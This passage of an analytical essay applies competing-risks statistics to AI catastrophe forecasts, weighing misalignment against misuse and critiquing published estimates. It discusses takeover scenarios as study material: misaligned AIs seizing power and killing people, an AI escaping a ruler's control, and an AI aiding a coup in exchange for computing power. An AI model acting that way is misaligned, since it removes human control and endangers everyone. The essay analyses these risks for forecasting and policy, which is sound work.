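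People could also lengthen the delay on purpose. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project has proposed postponing superintelligence until 2040. If the proposal worked and the other risks stayed at 2% a year, a delay of about 13 years would raise their share to 28%. Slower progress might lower that rate, since the AI available to terrorists and would-be dictators would also improve more slowly. Still, pessimists who expect to get the long delay they want should take misuse more seriously.

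## Whether solving alignment would leave the other risks unchanged

Postponing superintelligence would probably reduce the risk of misuse as well as misalignment, but solving alignment might increase the risk of misuse. The earlier calculations varied the probability of misalignment while holding the other risks at 20%, which is reasonable only if those risks are unrelated to misalignment.

A risk's stand-alone probability is how likely it would be if the rival risk vanished and nothing else changed. But whatever removes misalignment will usually affect misuse as well.

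### A halt and a technical solution

Halting the development of more powerful AI would remove most of the danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for MIRI, proposes that governments first build the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and later use them to halt frontier development. It lists loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in among the dangers. A halt would help with all of these, because terrorists and would-be dictators would be limited to the AI that already exists.

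If alignment has a technical solution, AI development continues and people know how to make a superintelligence do what they ask. Whoever controls one has far more power than anyone would have if development had halted. Someone might put the risk of misuse at 5% after a halt and 60% after a technical solution, and both figures would be correct answers to "how likely is misuse if misalignment goes away?"

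Medical statisticians have the same difficulty, as the earlier example of eliminating lung cancer by chemotherapy or by stopping smoking showed. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) argue in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* that a treatment's effect without competing events is well defined only if some well-defined intervention would eliminate those events. They give the example of infections caught in hospital, where going home is a competing event because a patient who has left can't catch one. We could ask how many patients would catch an infection if nobody went home, but no hospital would keep people who had recovered.

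Young and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a hormone treatment for prostate cancer immediately kills every patient by causing heart disease. In a narrow sense, the treatment prevents deaths from prostate cancer. They call this the total effect on cancer deaths, which includes any change in how many patients die of something else first. The direct effect is what the treatment would do to cancer deaths if nothing else could kill the patients. Alignment work can have both kinds of effect on misuse. It lets more futures last long enough for misuse to happen, and it may make misuse more dangerous in each of them.

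### Why data could not settle the question

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that we can't determine how two risks depend on each other from a record of which event came first and when, however complete the record is.

Take the earlier 100 patients, of whom heart disease kills 60 and cancer later kills 20. How many would have died of cancer without heart disease? That depends on what would have happened to the 60:

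| If heart disease had spared the 60 | Their cancer deaths | All cancer deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two diseases are independent | 30 | 50 |
| The same people are vulnerable to both | 60 | 80 |
| People vulnerable to one resist the other | 0 | 20 |

The hospital's records are identical in all three cases, including the date of every death. The cases differ only in deaths that never happened, so studying more patients of the same kind wouldn't help.

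Tsiatis showed that for any such record, some set of independent risks would produce exactly the same one. A model that assumes independence can therefore always be made to fit the deaths. A good fit is no evidence that the risks are independent, though researchers sometimes take it as support for that assumption.

The resulting error can be large. In one of Tsiatis's examples, the chance that an animal would withstand one disease until age t₁ and another until age t₂ is:

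exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂)

The last term links the diseases, so animals that resist one for a long time tend to die sooner from the other. If only the first disease existed, the chance of surviving to age t would be exp(−0.1t), or 37% at age 10. An analyst with perfect data who assumed the diseases were independent would calculate exp(−0.1t − 0.01t²), or 14% at age 10.

*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) shows that, under certain conditions, the theorem no longer applies if researchers also have data on characteristics that affect the risks, such as a patient's age. This approach requires data on many individuals who differ from one another, but humanity is a single case.

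None of these catastrophes has happened, so forecasts about AI lack even the kind of record that Tsiatis considered and rest on judgement. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, compares the subject today to climate science in the early twentieth century. Leading scientists then reached opposite conclusions about human-caused warming because they believed different simple models, and better models took decades to develop.

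One advantage of judgement over a registry is that we can ask a forecaster about a world that doesn't exist. But we have to specify how misalignment went away. Otherwise, one forecaster may imagine a halt to AI development and another an obedient superintelligence, and comparing their answers would tell us very little.

### Causes that raise both risks

Some conditions make every AI catastrophe more likely. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that competition between companies or countries encourages reckless development, which raises the risk of both takeover and misuse. Poor security probably raises both risks too. Someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can retrain it for any purpose, much as its developers could. A company that can't prevent such theft may also have trouble containing a misaligned model.

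The calculation changes if the risks share a cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to race to build superintelligence or to proceed carefully. Suppose also that a misalignment catastrophe would come before any other, and that the risks are independent within each kind of world.

| | Race | Care | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment, stand-alone | 90% | 30% | 60% |
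| Other risks, stand-alone | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Other risks, realised | 4% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Total | 94% | 37% | 65.5% |

The probability that one of the other catastrophes occurs is 5.5%, compared with the 10% (0.25 × 0.40) that the averages would give if the risks were independent. It is lower because the other risks are highest in the futures where misalignment is most likely to preempt them. A shared cause of this kind supports the pessimists' forecast by lowering the other risks' share of total catastrophe risk from 14% to 8%.

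The example also shows that the chance of another catastrophe after surviving misalignment differs from the chance if misalignment were eliminated. People who survive misalignment have about a 14% chance of suffering one of the other catastrophes (5.5% out of 40%). The chance is this low mostly because survivors tend to live in the careful world. If a technical solution removed misalignment from both worlds, the chance would be 25%, even if the solution did nothing to make misuse easier, because it would also save people in the reckless world. Young and colleagues show that when an unmeasured cause affects both events, even a randomised trial can fail to reveal what would happen if one of them were eliminated.

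Ending the race would lower the total probability of catastrophe from 65.5% to 37%. The probability that one of the other risks actually causes a catastrophe would rise slightly, from 5.5% to 7%, even though those risks would be less dangerous in themselves.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many social measures could reduce both risks in this way. Their examples include independent risk assessments before a company releases a model, clearer liability for harm, and checks on who the customers are. They are less sure about publishing a model's weights, which helps independent safety researchers and spreads power but also lets more people misuse the model.

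### How obedience helps the wrong people

In its steering argument, MIRI claims that misuse of a superintelligence is unlikely because nobody can steer one. If that is right, learning to steer one would make misuse more likely. Pessimists who rely on this argument can't also assume that misuse would stay as unlikely after alignment succeeded.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly argue that if a misaligned AI could overpower humanity, a group that controlled an equally capable aligned AI presumably could too.

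One answer is to align the AI with everybody. If it gives weight to the interests of every being that matters morally, it has no outsiders to harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this is possible in principle, so alignment doesn't by definition raise misuse risk, but they worry about the methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This works whatever the preferences are, so somebody else with access to the model can use RLHF to replace the original goals with their own. Constitutional AI, a variant in which an AI supplies most of the feedback, has the same weakness, and its inventors acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

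Giving the AI a firm goal of resisting misuse might help, since a superintelligence with that goal would probably be good at it. But customers want an assistant that does what they ask, and many safety researchers want AI that people can correct if its goals turn out wrong. An AI that accepts correction from its owners will also accept new goals from them, including bad ones.

Partial success at alignment could be the worst outcome, because an AI might obey well enough to carry out one catastrophic request and still be misaligned enough to take over later. But some research might reduce the risk of takeover without making AI much easier to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest giving AI limited goals, so that it has less reason to accumulate power, and making its behaviour harder to manipulate. They consider a tradeoff between takeover and misuse risk plausible for several current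 methods, but they call this speculative and don't estimate its size.

### Nielsen's case against alignment as the goal

Nielsen goes further and thinks much alignment work may have made extinction more likely. He considers it a mistake to focus on whether a superintelligence gets out of control, because he thinks the danger is the power such a system makes available, whether people or machines use it.

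Nielsen asks what would happen if there were a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows whether one exists, but a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola might be an example. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made chemical weapons and tried to bring about an apocalypse, shows that some organised groups would want such a recipe. A superintelligence could find one much sooner than human scientists would, and an aligned one might refuse to hand it over. But other developers could build systems without that restriction, or people could remove it. Nielsen cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who retrained a published model to be much more helpful with pandemic viruses for only a few hundred dollars.

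Nielsen argues that alignment research contributes to this danger by making AI easier to sell. His main example is RLHF, which made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market when earlier chatbots had often said offensive things. ChatGPT's success then helped start a race to build superintelligence. Nielsen expects this pattern to repeat, with each improvement in alignment making more powerful systems acceptable to customers and governments. He also expects armies and criminals to adapt the same techniques for their own use, and institutions to have less time to prepare.

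Alignment work could raise the other risks, but not the risk from misalignment, by making AI more obedient to bad people. It could also speed up AI in general, which would leave less time to prepare for any catastrophe, including one from misalignment.

The alignment researcher Steve Byrnes objected that a single superintelligence might come to dominate the world, in which case its goals would determine everything and alignment would be the problem to work on. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and that companies will pay for it anyway because they profit from it. He thinks alignment work has probably brought a dominant superintelligence closer while making one less likely to emerge, and admits that the issue is very complicated.

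### How large would the harm have to be?

The usual reply is that alignment may help some people misuse AI, but that this added risk is small compared with the fall in takeover risk. Inchul Yum had argued that making AI easier to align would probably do more harm than good. The philosopher Kirk-Giannini replied in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that we should weigh these effects by comparing the chance of a safe outcome if people adopt an alignment strategy with the chance if they don't.

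Kirk-Giannini thinks Yum's argument fails that test. Yum counted harms such as surveillance, most of which would probably happen with or without better alignment, but did not weigh the risk of a misalignment catastrophe. Yum also described the results of misalignment as often fairly harmless, such as when translation software garbles a name. Kirk-Giannini replies that people who fear a catastrophe have much more capable systems in mind. He agrees that easier access to biological weapons is a serious concern, but says Yum would have to show that it outweighs the reduction in danger from a rogue AI.

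The survival formula from earlier shows how much alignment research would have to raise the other risks to outweigh its benefit. Suppose the research cuts the probability of a misalignment catastrophe from 0.95 to 0.50. The chance of avoiding that catastrophe then rises tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.50. If the other risks start at 0.20, they would have to rise above 0.92 to outweigh this gain. The reply to Nielsen is therefore strong for someone who is pessimistic about alignment.

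For an optimist who expects research to cut the risk of misalignment from 0.10 to 0.05, the chance of getting past misalignment rises by only about 6%. An increase in the other risks from 0.20 to a little over 0.24 would cancel that gain. So Nielsen's argument should worry people who think alignment is fairly easy more than it worries MIRI.

The speed effect also seems modest if alignment is hard and the research succeeds. McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point. At that rate, a technique that brought superintelligence three years closer would add three points of risk, far fewer than the 45 removed in the pessimist's example. The calculation leaves out the years governments would lose, which matter most to Nielsen.

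Kirk-Giannini and Nielsen are also partly answering different questions. The world may well be safer with a solution to alignment than without one, even if the next researcher would do more good by working on governance. Nielsen's advice rests on the claim that companies will pay for enough alignment research. MIRI would be unlikely to accept this claim, because it thinks a solution is very far off.

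### From a small share to a large one

Even if alignment research is clearly worth doing, its success could make the other risks much more important. Suppose these risks have a probability of 0.60 in futures where alignment succeeds, because obedient superintelligence is so dangerous in human hands. The table compares this with the usual value of 0.20 as the probability of misalignment falls from 0.95 to 0.50. In every case, misalignment comes first.

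| | Other risks at 0.60 | Other risks at 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total risk, misalignment at 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Total risk, misalignment at 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Other risks realised, misalignment at 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Other risks realised, misalignment at 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

When the risk from misalignment is 0.95, the two columns give totals of 98% and 96%, so two pessimists who disagreed about the danger of obedient superintelligence would make nearly the same forecast. Once research has cut the risk from misalignment to 0.50, their totals are 20 points apart. In the first column, the realised probability of the other risks has risen from 0.03 to 0.30, and their share of the total from 3% to 38%. A small share for the other risks today is therefore a poor guide to their share after alignment research makes progress.

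The change could be larger still. In some of the 5% of futures that now escape misalignment, governments may have halted development, which would also lower the other risks. Suppose those risks average 0.20 across the 5%, but rise to 0.60 as technical success becomes the main way of escaping misalignment. The probability that one of them causes a catastrophe would then rise from 0.01 to 0.30, because ten times as many futures would escape misalignment and the other risks in those futures would be three times as high on average. The total probability of catastrophe would still fall, from 0.96 to 0.80.

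If a halt also cut misalignment risk to 0.50 but lowered the other risks to 0.10, their realised probability would be 0.05 and the total risk would be 0.55. Humanity would then have a 45% chance of avoiding every catastrophe, compared with 20% under the technical route.

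## Whether a catastrophe ends the sequence, and which cause it is counted under

These totals are calculated as if every catastrophe were final and had a single cause. Death is final for a patient, but an AI takeover or a pandemic that someone engineered with AI might leave billions of people alive. Either could also have more than one kind of cause.

### Would a takeover kill everyone?

MIRI expects a superintelligence to kill everybody. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research finds it implausible that this outcome is nearly certain. He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%.

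Greenblatt agrees with MIRI that if the AIs held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. But keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them, though perhaps in a shelter on a ruined planet. It might also expect a reward for sparing them, for example from an alien civilisation it met later.

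Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive of this kind at about 85%. They could still fail to save anyone, for instance if several AIs were racing to expand and none could risk the delay, so he puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15%. He adds about 4 percentage points for AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and about 5 for the takeover itself, since killing people might help the AIs to win or to stay in power. In the futures without extinction, he estimates that roughly 35% of people die, which brings the average share of people who die across all these futures to about half.

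Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort, and much of the result depends on the 85%. One reader who broadly accepted the argument put the chance that AIs would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that an AI would care about people for their own sake only if alignment work went very well, in which case there would probably be no takeover. If AIs without such a motive would kill everyone, the reader's figure implies a chance of extinction of roughly 85% or more.

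### Preemption without extinction

The preemption argument doesn't depend on who is right about this. It requires that a takeover prevent the other catastrophes, which a takeover could do without killing everyone. Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, with no human group controlling them. That leaves no power for a would-be dictator to seize. If the AIs cared enough to keep people alive, someone who wanted to release a virus would probably fail too, because AIs that had overpowered every government could presumably stop one person.

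This matters a lot in the original example, where misalignment has a probability of 0.95 and the other risks 0.20. If every takeover blocks the other risks, their realised probability is 0.01. If only a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, and survivors of the rest were as likely to cause the other catastrophes as people are today, it would be about 0.15.

This reasoning applies only to a complete takeover. If a misaligned AI seized one country, or killed a hundred million people in a failed attempt, the survivors would still have armies, governments and AI of their own, and could later suffer any of the other catastrophes.

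A human dictatorship is less final than an AI takeover, because a dictator who ran the world with AI could still lose control of the AI. Statisticians call risks semi-competing when one event prevents the other but not the reverse. *A New Parametric Accelerated Failure Time Model for Semi‐Competing Risks Data* describes the standard case, in which death prevents the onset of a disease but the disease doesn't prevent death. Similarly, a takeover would rule out a later dictatorship, but a dictatorship would rule out a later takeover only if the dictator had solved alignment or stopped developing AI.

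### Disasters that humanity survives

Early misuse could kill millions of people and still leave a later takeover possible, but it might change how likely that takeover was.

Statisticians handle such cases with an illness-death model, in which a person is healthy, ill or dead. A healthy person can die directly or fall ill first, and illness can change the hazard of death. A competing-risks model, by contrast, stops following people at the first event. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2026) explains the illness-death model and uses data from a trial of 929 patients with colon cancer, of whom 468 had a recurrence and 452 died. A count that stopped at the first event would include only 38 of the deaths, because the other 414 came after a recurrence.

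*Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* (Llopis-Cardona, Armero and Sanfélix-Gimeno, 2023) applied the model to 34,491 Spanish patients who had left hospital after breaking a hip. It estimated that a woman of 80 had a 14.3% chance of dying within a year without breaking a hip again. If she broke a hip again, her chance of dying in the following year was 23.2%. A competing-risks model gave nearly the same chance of dying without another break, but couldn't give the chance of dying after one.

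The difference doesn't prove that the second fracture caused the extra deaths, since frail people may be more likely both to fall and to die. Similarly, a world in which terrorists manage to kill millions of people with AI may be one where people were already bad at controlling AI.

In the AI version of the model, the illness is a misuse disaster that most people survive, and death is an AI takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that takeover becomes possible in five years and then has a hazard of 30% a year. The table shows how a disaster today might change the chance of a takeover.

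| Effect of the disaster | Takeover within 10 years | Takeover within 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 99% |
| AI progress stops for three years | 45% | 97% |
| Regulation halves the hazard | 53% | 89% |
| Weaker defences raise the hazard by half | 89% | 99.9% |

A disaster could delay AI by wrecking chip factories or causing a long recession. The delay greatly affects the risk of a later AI catastrophe over ten years but hardly changes it over twenty, unless people use the extra time to make AI safer. If the disaster leads to lasting regulation, that has a larger effect in the long run.

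A disaster could also weaken defences against a takeover. Governments might lack the money and staff to inspect AI companies, or rush to build more powerful AI to protect themselves from the next attack. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society can keep its equipment and experts and still lose the ability to organise them.

Some of these effects would probably fade. Among 70-year-old women in the hip study, the chance of dying within the next year was 14.8% just after a second fracture, but 8.3% for those who had already survived a year. The risk may have dropped partly because the frailest patients died first. Similarly, governments might rebuild their defences within a few years, or let the new regulations lapse.

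Whether a disaster would make a later AI takeover more or less likely matters to anyone deciding whether to work on misuse. Suppose a survivable disaster has a 30% chance of happening and would raise the probability of a takeover from 50% to 70%. Preventing it would then lower the overall chance of a takeover by six percentage points, a benefit that the earlier survival formula leaves out. If the disaster would instead frighten governments into regulating AI, preventing it could make a takeover more likely. That would be a poor reason to allow the disaster, because the calculation leaves out the people the disaster would kill and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

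### Collapse by accumulation

Humanity might also suffer many smaller disasters, none fatal by itself, that gradually make society more fragile until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this accumulative risk and contrasts it with decisive risk, in which a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, kills everyone or ruins humanity's future.

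Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made it nearly impossible to know what is true, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, disinformation hampers the recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

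One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the world recovered from COVID-19. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence of severe or prolonged damage is not enough to show that a loss is permanent.

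If superintelligence arrives within a few years, a takeover could easily come before a slow collapse of this kind. But long before society collapsed, citizens might stop trusting anything they read, which could make it easier for an AI or a group of plotters to take over the country.

The collapse in 2040 is also hard to assign to one risk. People may have launched the cyberattack deliberately, which would make it misuse. But a healthier society might have survived the same attack, and much of its fragility came from companies and governments that didn't intend to destroy anything.

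### Catastrophes with two kinds of cause

Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, calls an outcome misuse if people wanted it and misalignment if the AI did, but finds these labels less helpful for specific scenarios. Scenarios that fit neither label are easy to construct.

In one such case, a ruler seizes power with an AI's help and puts it in charge of the army, and the AI then escapes the ruler's control and takes over. In another, a misaligned AI helps a group of officers stage a coup because they will give it more computing power, but the officers stay in charge. In a third, two companies are racing each other, and one releases a system that its own staff think is unsafe, which then takes over.

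*Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* is about cases like the careless release ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Calling the result an accident makes an obvious danger sound unforeseeable, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended it.

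A forecaster who has to choose one label could ask what started the catastrophe or who ended up in control. In these three cases, the two questions give opposite answers:

| Case | What started it | Who ends up in control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruler's AI escapes | The ruler's seizure of power | AI |
| AI helps with a coup | The AI's own goals | People |
| Careless release | Competition between companies | AI |

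Even these answers are open to dispute. The officers might have been planning a coup long before the AI offered to help.

### How statisticians choose one cause of death

Deaths often have several causes too. In Australia, deaths in 2017 involved an average of 3.4 causes (Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues, 2022, *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes*). Official statistics usually count only the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. The World Health Assembly adopted rules for choosing the underlying cause so that all countries would count in the same way (World Health Organization, *Cause of death*).

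In one example from the World Health Organization's coding guide, a death certificate says that a patient died of sepsis caused by peritonitis, and mentions a ruptured appendix in a separate section. The coder chooses appendicitis with rupture because it obviously caused the peritonitis. The choice can be arbitrary when a chain has two possible starts. In another example, a doctor has listed hardening of the arteries and stomach cancer on the same line, and either could have led to the final pneumonia. The coder chooses hardening of the arteries because the doctor listed it first.

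Finding the start of the chain would be harder for AI catastrophes. People build every AI system, so under a strict rule every AI catastrophe could count as human-caused. Medical coders avoid this problem by considering only what the doctor wrote on the death certificate.

A count of underlying causes can also miss a condition that contributes to many deaths but rarely starts the chain of events leading to them. Bishop and colleagues found that high blood pressure was not among the 20 leading underlying causes of death in Australia in 2015–17, yet it ranked fourth by number of mentions and appeared on the records of 12.8% of deaths. Similarly, competition between AI developers could contribute to a takeover, a coup or the theft of a model, but a forecast that assigned one cause to each catastrophe might never list it.

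Counting every mention avoids this, but a death with three causes then counts three times, and the figures add up to more than the number of people who died. In *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death*, Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2016) instead divide each death among its causes. In their preferred method, the underlying cause gets half, and conditions outside the main chain share the rest. If chronic lung disease leads to fatal pneumonia in a patient who also has diabetes and dementia, the lung disease gets half of the death, and diabetes and dementia get a quarter each. They concede that the choice of one half is subjective, but say that giving the underlying cause the whole death is subjective too.

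The choice of method can greatly change the share of deaths attributed to a cause. In the Australian data, diabetes accounts for 3.0% of deaths as the underlying cause, 4.0% when each death is split in this way, and 10.6% when every mention counts.

### How much the label can change

Suppose the total risk from AI is 20 percentage points. Of these, 8 come from futures in which the cause is purely misalignment, 5 from futures in which it is purely human, and 7 from mixed cases. The shares depend on what a forecaster does with the 7:

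| Treatment of the mixed cases | Misalignment's share | Human causes' share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All counted as human | 40% | 60% |
| Split equally | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| All counted as misalignment | 75% | 25% |
| Counted under both | 75% | 60% |

If each catastrophe is counted under only one cause, misalignment's share can be anywhere from 40% to 75%, depending only on how mixed cases are labelled. Of two forecasters who expect the same futures, one could report 40% and the other 75%. At least one published forecast counts mixed cases as loss of control, which moves misalignment's share toward the higher figure.

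The benefit of removing a cause doesn't depend on which cause the mixed catastrophes are counted under. If every mixed catastrophe needs both causes, removing misalignment would eliminate 15 of the 20 points, and removing the human causes would eliminate 12. These add up to 27 rather than 20 because either step would prevent all the mixed cases.

The true gains may be smaller, because some mixed catastrophes would still happen in another form. If the ruler's AI had stayed obedient, the ruler could have used it to set up a lasting dictatorship. The AI's escape preempted that dictatorship, so solving alignment would only have replaced one catastrophe with another.

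### Doing without a single cause

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo suggests dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become more independent, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. Its behaviour may then look much the same as if it had chosen the goal itself.

Ngo argues that the defences overlap as well. Developers can monitor users with much of the same equipment they use to monitor AI. Detecting an AI that will suddenly turn on its owners resembles detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model. Ngo thinks that for governments, who has the AI often matters more than whether it is misaligned. Someone worried about terrorists making biological weapons might want to restrict open models. Someone worried about governments making those weapons might want open models for defence, because governments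 will have powerful AI in any case.

Ngo proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. Either the humans or the AIs might be in charge, and nobody may know which. The term fits the coup case well, since the people trying to stop a coup would have to defeat the whole group, whoever was leading it.

The distinction still matters for some defences. Training an AI to follow instructions reliably would help against a system with its own goals, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that it can't prevent harm when the instruction itself is harmful. MIRI's steering argument also depends on the distinction, because MIRI claims that the humans in such a coalition would not stay in charge once the AI was a superintelligence.

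Sienicki and Sienicki keep the causes separate but don't try to divide the total among them. They describe the routes to catastrophe as "neither mutually exclusive nor assumed independent" and divide the probability by outcome:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E without C)

Here E means that humanity goes extinct, suffers an unrecoverable collapse, or permanently loses control of its future. C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI. If C has a probability of 30% and leads to E half the time, the first term is 15 percentage points. The second term covers cases where E happens without C, for example if people gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they can't take them back. If that adds 5 points, the total is 20%. The two terms can't overlap, so the sum is correct even if the causes are mixed.

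With this method, a permanent takeover counts as an ending whether it kills everyone or nobody, so the disagreement between Greenblatt and MIRI about survivors doesn't affect the total. A human dictatorship is a less clear case. Sienicki and Sienicki's measure of humanity's influence over its future leaves open how that influence is shared among people, so a dictator's influence could count as humanity's.

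The formula also doesn't show how much of the risk comes from misalignment. A forecaster could get closer to that share by sorting the endings according to who holds power afterwards. The ruler's escaped AI would then count under AI and the officers' coup under people, and no future would count twice. Extinction would still have to be divided by cause, because a virus that killed everyone could have come from a terrorist, a misaligned AI or both.

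## What published estimates imply about the risk shares

Some forecasters have divided the risk from AI by cause despite these problems. Their figures give a risk share only if they cover both misalignment and the other catastrophes, over the same period and under the same conditions. Most published estimates cover only one or the other. Few forecasters explain whether they mean realised probabilities, which already account for preemption, or stand-alone ones, though we can sometimes tell from their calculations.

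### Researchers' shares in 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked for risk shares directly. It was sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. It asked how likely each of several scenarios was, supposing that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe. The answers are realised shares, because the question assumes that the catastrophe has happened and leaves only the scenario uncertain.

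Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI. In the first, a single superintelligence takes over. In the second, training accidentally makes several AIs power-hungry, and they push humans aside. In the third, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure until people lose some of their influence over the future. The median researcher gave these three a total of 50%. The rest went to wars that AI had made worse, deliberate misuse and "other scenarios", some of which may also have involved misalignment.

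The researchers disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one of them gave a probability of 70% or more. They rated their confidence in their answers at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The paper also acknowledges that the scenarios may not have been fully exclusive.

About 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the single-superintelligence scenario since they entered the field. The paper points out that they didn't necessarily find it less plausible, since they may have come to expect something else to happen first. In that case, they would be expecting another event to preempt a misalignment catastrophe.

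### The 2023 contest entry

In 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI risk. One entry estimated how likely humanity was to suffer an existential catastrophe by losing control of AGI, if someone built AGI by 2070. It put the total risk from all other kinds of AGI catastrophe at about the same level. The figures are more than three years old, but the entry sets out every step, so readers can see where the even split came from.

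They started with Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts. In May 2023 its users gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. If there was such a catastrophe, they gave a 46% chance that an AI failure would be the cause. The authors multiplied these and then divided by 65%, a probability of AGI by 2070 based on a model by Ajeya Cotra:

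0.38 × 0.46 ≈ 0.17  
0.17 / 0.65 ≈ 0.26

The division turns a probability across all futures into one for futures with AGI by 2070. It assumes that no AI catastrophe would happen without AGI by that date.

The paper then divided the 26% among sixteen kinds of future, based on whether competition between developers and between countries is intense or mild, whether AI progresses from AGI to superintelligence quickly or slowly, whether one AI or several end up dominant, and whether the AI is aligned. These futures exclude one another, and their shares of AGI catastrophes add up to 100%. For example, the paper gave 60% to intense competition, 50% to fast progress in that case, 60% to a single dominant AI after that, and 70% to its being misaligned. Multiplying the four gives that kind of future 12.6% of all AGI catastrophes.

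They then estimated what share of the catastrophes in each kind of future would come from loss of control, with answers ranging from 1% to 70%. The rest included engineered pandemics, nuclear wars, permanent totalitarian rule and futures that fell well short of what humanity could have achieved. Finally, they estimated how often humanity would be unable to recover. The table shows the combined results, with the middle row calculated from their totals.

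| | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of all AGI catastrophes | 35% | 65% | 100% |
| How often humanity can't recover | 63% | 35% | 45% |
| Probability of an existential catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Probability of a recoverable one | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

Other causes therefore have a share of 51%. The Metaculus figure doesn't affect this share, because it multiplies both columns equally. The near-even split comes entirely from the authors' judgements about the sixteen futures.

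The 26% matters more for the size of each risk, but it may not suit the way the paper used it. Metaculus users gave most of the remaining probability of a global catastrophe to nuclear war and biology, and someone who expected terrorists to design a virus with AI could easily have counted it under biology. The paper assigned 65% of the 26% to causes that include pandemics and nuclear wars. If Metaculus users meant the 26% to cover only loss of control, the existential risk from loss of control would be about 16% (63% of 26%), nearly three times the published 5.7%.

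The paper also treats a third Metaculus forecast, a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, as some support for its estimate. It multiplies the 68% by 17% to get 12%, close to its own total of 11.7%. But the 11.7% is conditional on AGI by 2070, while the 12% covers all futures. Conditional on AGI by 2070, the Metaculus figure would be about 18%.

### Mixed cases and missing dates

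The estimate for loss of control includes mixed cases, such as a nuclear war that countries start because a misaligned AI has spread so much confusion. If a third of the 5.7 points for loss of control came from mixed cases, counting those under human causes instead would cut the share of loss of control from 49% to about 32%.

Another choice, to classify catastrophes by loss of control instead of misalignment, has the opposite effect. The AI is misaligned in 64% of the catastrophes in the tree, but people lose control of it in only 35%. So in at least 29% of the catastrophes, the AI is misaligned but the tree lists a different cause, such as people misusing an AI they still control. A forecaster who classified by misalignment might move some of these into the first column.

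None of the sixteen futures has a date. The results look like realised probabilities because the outcomes are exclusive, but the method did not require a judgement about which catastrophe would come first. This omission makes little difference to the split because the risks are so small. If 5.7% and 6.0% were instead stand-alone probabilities of independent risks, the other causes' share would be 50% if loss of control came first and 53% if it came last.

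It makes more difference to the recoverable catastrophes. Those happen in 14.3% of the futures, and the calculation stops at the first catastrophe in each future, although people who recovered from an engineered pandemic would presumably still have to face AGI.

A commenter with experience in biosecurity asked why early detection, quarantine and fast vaccine production wouldn't work against a pandemic made with AI, and noted that the entry ignored cyberattacks. The reply was that AI might create very unusual strains. It also conceded the omission of cyberattacks, and said the entry could have been better if it had involved talking to a few researchers instead of relying so much on published work.

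### Christiano's breakdown

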